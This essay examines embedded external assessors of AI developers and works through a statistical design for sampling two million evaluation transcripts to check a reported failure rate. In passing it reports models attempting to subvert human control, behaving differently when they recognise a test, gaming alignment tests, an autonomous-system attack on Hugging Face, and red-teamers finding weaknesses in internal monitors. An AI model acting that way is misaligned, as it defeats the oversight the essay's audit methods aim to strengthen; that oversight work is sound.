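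Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The update was published on October 15, during METR's eleven weeks at the company. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all the relevant safety information because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

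Employee-like access could especially help with random selection. If assessors can search the developer's files themselves, they can draw a sample without requesting each transcript, so the developer has less chance to learn which records they will read. They might also find test runs that the developer's summary omits. Neither benefit is certain, because even employees can be barred from parts of a developer's systems.

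### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the promise followed an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work with the company. The table is based on their announcements and on OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

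| Assessor | What it will study | Records or systems it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems and behaviour they have flagged |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The models' internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records |
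| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Selected tests, transcripts from earlier runs, and safety arguments |

METR's assignment comes closest to a sampling inspection. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at tasks and training rewards the successful ones. Each attempt leaves a transcript. METR will study one such training run, so it could sample from a definite set of transcripts. It will set its own priorities and choose its searches and analyses within the agreed access. OpenAI's description mentions "sampling" versions of the model and their transcripts, but in machine learning, sampling a model usually means having it produce new output. In that description, OpenAI doesn't promise a complete list of attempts, a random selection or a minimum number of transcripts.

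The limits on Transluce's work are clearer. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work beginning in early December 2026. The staff can review "select" tests and "a large number of transcripts" from earlier training and testing. If OpenAI does the selecting, it sets the sampling frame. An assessor given complete access to 10 of the 40 suites in the example archive could read every transcript in them and still not learn whether the scores in the other 30 were correct.

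Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. That disclosure would be especially useful if it covered individual transcripts. Auditors would count a withheld transcript as an error unless they could check it another way, but readers can apply that rule only if they know how many transcripts OpenAI withheld.

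In six weeks, one person could read about 1,440 transcripts at ten minutes each. If the example archive contained 1,000 hidden failures, a random sample of that size would have roughly an even chance of including at least one. The pilot would need a little more than four full-time readers for a 95% chance.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. In that time, the team could read about 25,000 transcripts if it did nothing else. That is more than four times the sample needed to check a claim about the whole example archive, but only about a ninth of the 226,000 transcripts needed to check a separate claim about each suite.

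Assessors also have limited access to staff. NPR reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

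These restrictions can matter even to an inspector who has the transcripts, because staff conversations are one way to learn about runs that the developer never archived, such as a batch that someone repeated after a bad result. Without a run log that the developer can't edit, the inspector may have few other ways to find such runs.

### What assessors may publish

OpenAI's earlier contracts were more restrictive about publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces clauses that required assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. The company said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It also treated the output of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work assessors produced with them. An assessor who counted 20 failures in an unreleased model's transcripts might therefore have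 needed permission to publish that count. One clause made the terms of the agreement confidential.

The new arrangements let assessors explain more. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then describe how the redactions limit what readers can conclude. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

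Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings.

The right to report a redaction is useful, but it doesn't replace the missing result. Suppose an assessor tests 20 claims and the developer suppresses the three unfavourable results. If readers know about the suppressions, they can at least be suspicious. Otherwise, they would see only 17 confirmed claims and might conclude that every test had gone well, much as doctors once saw mostly the favourable antidepressant trials.

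Developers can also ask for time before publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix the problems they find. A delay is reasonable if an assessor has found a security hole that others could exploit. If a summary claim is false, the assessor should publish both the original figure and the correction. If the developer could correct the figure first and have the assessor confirm only the new one, readers would learn nothing from the inspection about how reliable the developer's other figures were.

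### Testing claims inside a company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that assessors need the same access as employees because tests of a finished model come too late. A model can cause harm while the developer is still training it or using it internally, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test. An archive of evaluation transcripts can therefore be complete and still leave out the most important behaviour. An inspector would need separate sampling frames for transcripts from training and internal use.

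Apollo has organised its work at OpenAI around four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes. A clear claim helps an assessor decide what evidence to collect. Random sampling suits some of the four claims better than others.

One claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single attempt would make it false, so a scanner that covers every record would be more useful than a random sample. The same applies to the claim that strong tests don't make models attempt subversion, which one success by a tester would disprove.

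Apollo also claims that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion. An assessor can test this by planting examples and counting how many the monitoring system catches. If it catches all 59 in a random set, the assessor can conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of examples of that kind. It might still miss other kinds.

Outsiders have already looked for such gaps. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found weaknesses. These exercises don't measure how often the monitors fail, but they show why a figure such as Anthropic's "less than 0.01%" for detected workarounds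 should be reported with a measured detection rate. If a monitor caught half of all workarounds, the true rate would be twice the reported one.

An assessor checking Apollo's remaining claim, that training did not encourage subversion, would have to examine what the training rewarded. The assessor could use a random sample of attempts to estimate how often the graders rewarded deceptive ones, but would also have to judge what the model had learned from them.

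The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) doesn't think verification is the most urgent task. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and that models may have learned to do well on alignment tests without being safe. She is right that checking scores can't settle whether a test measures the right thing. But system cards contain some precise claims about test results, and readers already rely on them. An assessor can check those figures before the science of AI risk is settled.

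*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four AI assurance levels, ranging from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. An inspector could use the lower levels to look for honest grading errors, but would need the kind of independent run log that belongs at the highest level to detect deliberate omissions.

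The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which assessors should work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. Such documentation lets readers compare assessments. It would also be a natural place to state how many transcripts an assessor read and who selected them, since access to transcripts provides no evidence about their scores until someone reads some of them. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

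### What the law allows inspectors to demand

All these assessors depend on the developer's consent, but the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying false or incomplete information.

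The Act doesn't list transcripts or run logs, but the phrase "any additional information" is probably broad enough to include both. The Commission could therefore ask for a complete list of runs and choose the sample itself. It could also demand records that a private assessor could get only if the developer agreed. But it can't demand a transcript that the developer no longer has, so the rules on which records developers have to keep also matter.

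The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to keep descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after releasing a model. A developer might keep these descriptions but delete the full transcripts, and then nobody could repeat the grading.

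California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about that risk. A developer that redacts a published document has to describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law doesn't require an outside audit or give the state a routine right to inspect evaluation transcripts. An investigator might obtain them if something else first raised suspicion of a violation.

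New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to keep enough detail about their safety tests for outsiders to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

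### A sample of five

The EU code requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can later ask for more, but the code does not specify how many. The samples are meant to help officials interpret the results, and five may be enough to show them what a test looks like.

Five transcripts are far too few to verify a low failure rate. If an official read five random transcripts from one suite and found no discrepancies, the suite's discrepancy rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Sampling five from each of the 40 suites in the example archive would produce 200 transcripts, and the chance that they included at least one of 1,000 hidden failures would be about 10%. The developer also draws the samples, so officials have to trust that it drew them at random and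 only once.

None of the three documents (the code, Transluce's terms and OpenAI's description of METR's assignment) sets a detection probability. The last two also give no sample size or method of selection. The AI Office could fix most of this under the existing code by asking for 150 transcripts from each suite instead of five, and choosing them itself after the developer has committed to the archive. These 6,000 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000 hidden failures, even if all the failures were in one suite.

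## An inspection of two million transcripts, worked through

Besides asking for 150 transcripts from each suite, an inspector has to secure the archive, allow for readers' mistakes, decide what each possible result will mean and write a statement that outsiders can interpret. The design below covers these steps for the example archive of 2,000,000 transcripts. It is an illustration, not an established standard, and the results are invented.

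The developer's claim that the failure rate is at most 0.1% is true as long as the archive contains no more than 1,000 hidden failures besides the 1,000 recorded ones.

### Step 1: Fix the archive and check the totals

The inspector and the developer first agree in writing on what counts as a failure, how to treat unreadable transcripts and what the inspector will conclude from each number of discrepancies. The developer then hands over a hash of every transcript and score, along with a manifest of all the runs. The two sides roll dice for the random seed only after the inspector has the hashes and the manifest.

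Next, a computer checks that every run number in the archive appears in the run log, and that every entry in the log appears in the archive. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) tells auditors of US federal agencies to test whether a population is complete and valid before sampling from it. According to the manual, data from an independent outside source are generally more reliable than an organisation's own data, and internal data are more reliable if the accounting staff can't manipulate them. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider's log of requests to the model is better evidence than a list from the team that ran the tests.

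Evaluators often remove incomplete runs before analysis, so the inspector should ask for the records from before this clean-up. Dubois and colleagues checked that each combination of test and model had the same number of runs. The inspector can easily do the same here, since every suite should have exactly 50,000 runs.

Finally, the computer recounts the scores and compares the totals with the developer's published figures. Suppose everything matches.

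### Step 2: Draw the sample

The inspector draws 149 recorded passes at random from each of the 40 suites, or 5,960 in all. The inspector leaves out recorded failures because only a recorded pass can be a hidden failure.

The number 149 comes from the case in which one broken grader produced all 1,000 hidden failures. They would make up 2% of that grader's suite, and the chance of missing them all would be

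0.98^149 = 4.9%

If the hidden failures were instead spread evenly, each suite would contain 25. A suite has about 49,975 recorded passes, so the chance that all 1,000 hidden failures escape would be

(1 − 149/49,975)^1,000 = 5.05%

Every other arrangement gives a result between these two. The detection probability is therefore about 95% wherever the failures are. (Reading a 150th transcript from each suite would raise the lowest figure from 94.95% to just above 95%.)

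A simple random sample of 5,960 transcripts from the whole archive would have nearly the same chance of finding a hidden failure, but the least-sampled suite would typically contribute only about 125. With equal numbers drawn from each suite, 149 clean transcripts from any one suite show with 95% confidence that its discrepancy rate is below 2%. A sample of that size would reveal a badly broken grader, but it is much too small to support a separate claim of a 0.1% discrepancy rate for one suite.

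### Step 3: Allow for failures that readers miss

Suppose the readers catch 70% of the planted failures in a test. The inspector divides 149 by 0.7 and rounds up, which gives 213 transcripts per suite, or 8,520 in all.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to plan a search for faulty tests. To rule out a flaw in more than 5% of transcripts, they calculated that they would need about 75 clean transcripts if readers caught 80% of the flaws, and about 120 if readers caught half. The example archive's limit of 0.05% is 100 times stricter. Scaling the 75 to that limit, and to readers who catch 70%, gives about 8,570 transcripts, nearly the same number as in the plan here.

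The 80% figure was an assumption, and Mohl and colleagues warn that their human graders may have missed some flaws. They calculated that a usable estimate of a scanner's sensitivity takes about 100 confirmed cases. Even after choosing many flagged transcripts for their final test, they confirmed no more than 62 cases of any one flaw. If a flaw occurs naturally in one in 2,000 transcripts, an inspector would have to go through about 200,000 to find 100 examples, so planted failures are the only practical option.

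Having two people read each transcript would be less efficient than enlarging the sample. If two readers each caught 70% of failures and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 91%. The sample would shrink to 6,560 transcripts, but reading each twice would take 13,120 readings. In practice, the two readers would also tend to miss the same difficult cases, so a second reader is more useful for checking flagged transcripts.

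### Step 4: Work out the cost

Reading 8,520 transcripts at 20 minutes each takes 2,840 hours. Six people working 40 hours a week would need about 12 weeks. At $100 an hour, the reading would cost $284,000.

Twenty minutes is a low estimate for agent transcripts. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), experienced data scientists took about 20 minutes per customer-service transcript and 30 minutes per data-science transcript to review errors that AI judges had already flagged and located. *Counsel* also cites a figure of about two hours for transcripts from SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a reviewer of telephone conversations took 24 to 36 minutes per case and finished 10 to 15 cases a day. If ten of the 40 suites needed two hours per transcript and the others 20 minutes, the inspection would take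 6,390 hours.

If an AI reader screened the whole archive first and wrongly flagged 1% of good transcripts, people would have to check about 20,000 false alarms, which would take more than twice as long as reading the random sample.

The scanners that Mohl and colleagues tested did worse. They used two AI models to look for four kinds of flaw, including leaked answers and broken tools. Depending on the model and the flaw, a scanner caught 17% to 93% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3% to 16% of the other transcripts. Some false alarms came from misreading the test, as when one model flagged ordinary remarks from a simulated customer as leaked answers. Combining the two models' scores in a way that favoured agreement cut false alarms to between 2% and 4%, but caught only 10% to 52% of the flaws.

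| What people read | Transcripts | Hours at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| The random sample | 8,520 | 2,840 |
| All false alarms, at a rate of 1% | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| All false alarms, at a rate of 3% | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| All false alarms, at a rate of 16% | 320,000 | 107,000 |

People would also have to check a random sample of the transcripts that the AI reader had passed. In a similar check reported in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of AI agents in business workflows, two reviewers examined 60 agent messages that an automatic system had labelled ungrounded and 60 that it had labelled grounded. Both reviewers confirmed all 60 grounded labels, but one confirmed only 32 of the ungrounded labels and the other only 30. Finding no errors among the grounded labels is encouraging, but a sample of 60 can't rule out an error rate of almost 5%. In the example archive, that rate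 would mean nearly 100,000 hidden failures.

The AI reader would be more useful for quickly trying to disprove the claim. In the earlier example, a scanner caught 90% of 1,000 hidden failures and wrongly flagged 1% of good transcripts, so about 4% of its flags were correct. Human readers who catch 70% of failures would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 98 flagged transcripts, which would take only 33 hours to read. If they find none, the inspector still needs the full random sample.

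The cost of running the AI reader also matters. Choi and colleagues found that an AI judge reduced the number of human labels needed for six pairs of models. For those pairs, using the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. A 20-minute reading at $100 an hour costs about $33, more than any of those break-even prices. But their judges read short exam questions, which are much cheaper to process than long agent transcripts.

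### Step 5: Interpret the discrepancies

Reading 8,520 transcripts with 70% sensitivity is equivalent to reading about 5,960 perfectly, so each discrepancy the readers find represents about 335 hidden failures in the archive.

To get a 95% upper limit, the inspector multiplies 335 by 3.00 if there are no discrepancies, 4.74 if there is one and 7.75 if there are three. These factors come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. For example, a sample that contains 4.74 discrepancies on average will contain one or none only 5% of the time. The calculation treats the 40 draws as one random sample, which is reasonable because the inspector took the same share of each suite.

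| Discrepancies found | Best estimate of hidden failures | 95% upper limit | Upper limit on the true failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 335 | about 1,600 | 0.13% |
| 3 | about 1,000 | about 2,600 | 0.18% |

If there are no discrepancies, the inspector reports that the sample supports the claim.

One discrepancy leaves the claim unconfirmed, although the best estimate of the true failure rate is only 0.067%. The inspector should find out what caused the wrong score, as GAO requires of auditors who find that staff did not follow a control. A faulty marking rule may have affected thousands of other transcripts, and the inspector can ask for a list of them.

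The inspector can't keep reading more transcripts until the result improves. GAO's manual says that enlarging this kind of sample is generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for it. Auditors who expect a lapse start with a larger sample. At 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, GAO's table allows no lapses in a sample of 45 items, one in a sample of 78, two in a sample of 105 and three in a sample of 132.

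A planned second stage would suit the example archive. The inspector could read 229 transcripts per suite instead of 213 and confirm the claim if there were no discrepancies. If there were exactly one, the inspector would read another 190 per suite and confirm the claim if those had none. The risk of confirming a false claim would stay just under 5%. The first stage would take about 213 hours longer than the original plan, and the second, if needed, would add about 2,530 hours.

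This would make the inspection fairer to a developer whose records are good but imperfect. If the archive contained 200 hidden failures, the claim would be true, but the original plan would confirm it only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the two-stage plan. An inspector who wants to allow for several extensions could use a confidence sequence, as Shekhar and colleagues do for company accounts.

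With three discrepancies, the best estimate of the true failure rate is almost exactly the claimed limit. The inspector should report that the sample doesn't support the claim, without calling the claim false. The developer could replace it with "at most 0.18%", which the sample does support at 95% confidence.

All three discrepancies were in the same suite, which suggests that its grader is faulty. If discrepancies were spread evenly over the archive, three would fall in the same suite only about once in 1,600 times. The developer could repair the grader, regrade the affected transcripts and submit the archive again, with new hashes and a new random draw.

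### Step 6: Turn detection into belief

Someone who relies on a clean inspection wants to know how likely the developer's claim is to be false, which depends partly on how common false claims are. Vets have the same problem when they test a sample of animals to show that a country is free from a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, distinguish the sensitivity of a survey, which is the chance of detecting a disease that is present, from the probability of freedom, which is the chance that the disease is absent given that the survey found nothing.

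Suppose 10% of summaries like the developer's are materially false. Among 1,000 archives, 100 would have false summaries, and the inspection would wrongly pass five of them. If it also passed the other 900, 0.6% of the archives it passed would have false summaries. That share would be 4.8% if half of all summaries were false, and 31% if 90% were.

Researchers sometimes confuse these two probabilities. *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes plans for an African swine fever survey on Atauro Island in Timor-Leste. The researchers calculated that testing 29 animals from a population of 5,000 would give them a 95% chance of detecting the disease if it had infected 10% of the population. They described the remaining 5% as the probability that the population was diseased if all 29 tests were negative. That would be correct only if the probability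 of disease in the population had been about 51% before the survey.

The same researchers had planned a similar survey in Oecusse, a part of Timor-Leste whose land borders are all with Indonesia. Before they collected samples, Indonesia reported its first cases. They decided that Oecusse was probably at high risk or already infected, so they measured how common the disease was instead of trying to prove its absence. An inspector should likewise consider outside evidence, such as a credible report from an employee that a grader was broken.

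Nobody knows how often developers' summaries are materially false, so an inspector should publish the result for several starting probabilities. Election auditors who use Bayesian methods also choose starting probabilities, in their case for the possible vote shares, and then calculate the chance that the reported winner lost. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) compares these methods with risk-limiting audits. For the starting probabilities that maximise the risk, a 5% risk limit corresponds to stopping when the chance that the reported winner lost falls to 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, which is the same as the figure above for an inspector who starts at 50%.

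The calculation also assumes that every true claim passes. Meletis and colleagues explain that vets usually assume no false positives because they investigate every positive result. A second reading of flagged transcripts serves the same purpose, but an archive can contain real hidden failures even when the claim is true. If every archive with a true claim contained 200 of them, only 55% would pass. A clean result would then lower a 10% starting probability that the claim is false to 1%, not 0.6%. But some false claims would be false by a wide margin, and an archive with 2,000 hidden failures would escape detection only about once in 400 inspections.

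*Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* notes that vets can choose a sample size to reach either a desired sensitivity or a desired probability of freedom. An inspector who wanted a clean result to leave only a 1% chance of a false claim would need about 6,840 transcripts if the starting probability were 10%, and 13,120 if it were 50%. (Both figures assume that all true archives pass.)

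An inspector can also choose the sample size by weighing the cost of a mistake. If 10% of claims are false and the inspection misses 5% of those, it has a 0.5% chance of accepting a false claim. If relying on a false claim would cost $100 million, the expected loss is $500,000. Doubling the sample would reduce that to about $25,000 and add $284,000 in reading costs, so it would be worth doing, though it would not be if the false claim would cost $50 million.

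### Change the assumptions

The table shows how changing one assumption affects the inspection of 8,520 transcripts. The third column gives the chance that the claim is false after a clean result, if that chance was 10% before the inspection.

| Change | Detection probability | Chance that the claim is false | Sample needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.6% | 8,520 |
| Readers catch 30% of failures | 72% | 3.0% | 19,880 |
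| Only 100 hidden failures are tolerable | 26% | 7.6% | about 84,300 |
| The developer deleted failures from both the archive and the run log | 0% | 10% | none is large enough |

If readers catch only 30% of failures, the inspection still provides useful evidence, and the inspector can restore the 95% by reading for about 6,600 hours. A limit ten times stricter requires about 28,100 hours, or 14 working years, which a regulator could fund if the claim were important enough.

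The inspection fails if the developer edits the run log. The last row assumes that every false claim results from deletions. Suppose instead that the initial 10% chance of a false claim consists of 5% from hidden failures in the archive and 5% from deleted runs. A clean sample would lower the chance to 5.5%, and reading all two million transcripts perfectly would lower it only to 5.3%.

The inspector should therefore get an independent run log before paying anyone to read. Without one, the inspector should limit the conclusion to the runs supplied. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants*, a study of a sheep and goat disease in Georgia and Armenia, limits its conclusions in the same way. It excludes unsampled areas from its calculations of disease freedom and states that the results are valid only for the sampled areas.

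### Write the statement

GAO requires auditors to document the sampling method, the sample size and the reason for it, the tolerable error, the checks for completeness, the items tested and the results. An inspector's public statement should cover the same points. If the statement uses an AI reader's figures, it should also disclose whether the inspector corrected them for the AI's errors, since *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that uncorrected figures are generally biased. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reports should describe the human-labelled data used for the correction and explain which sources of chance variation the confidence interval covers.

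If the inspector found one discrepancy under the original plan, the report would say that the sample did not confirm the 0.1% limit but did support a limit of 0.13%. If the inspector found no discrepancies, the statement could read as follows.

> The developer claims that at most 0.1% of 2,000,000 test runs were failures. Its archive records 1,000 failures, or 0.05%, so the claim is false if more than 1,000 other failures were recorded as passes. Before we chose the sample, the developer gave us a hash of every transcript and score. We matched all the run numbers to a log kept by an independent cloud provider and found no unexplained differences. We also recomputed the developer's published figures from the individual scores. We fixed the sample size and the rule for our conclusion before the draw, then selected 213 recorded passes at random from each of the 40 test suites. We read all 8,520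 in full and found no failures. In a separate test, our readers caught 70% of planted failures. At that rate, if the archive contained 1,000 hidden failures, we had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how likely it was to be true before the inspection. Our conclusion applies only to the runs in the log, and the archive may still contain a smaller number of hidden failures, or failures of a kind that our readers cannot recognise. We list the run numbers of all the transcripts we read in an annex, so that another inspector with access to the archive can repeat our work.
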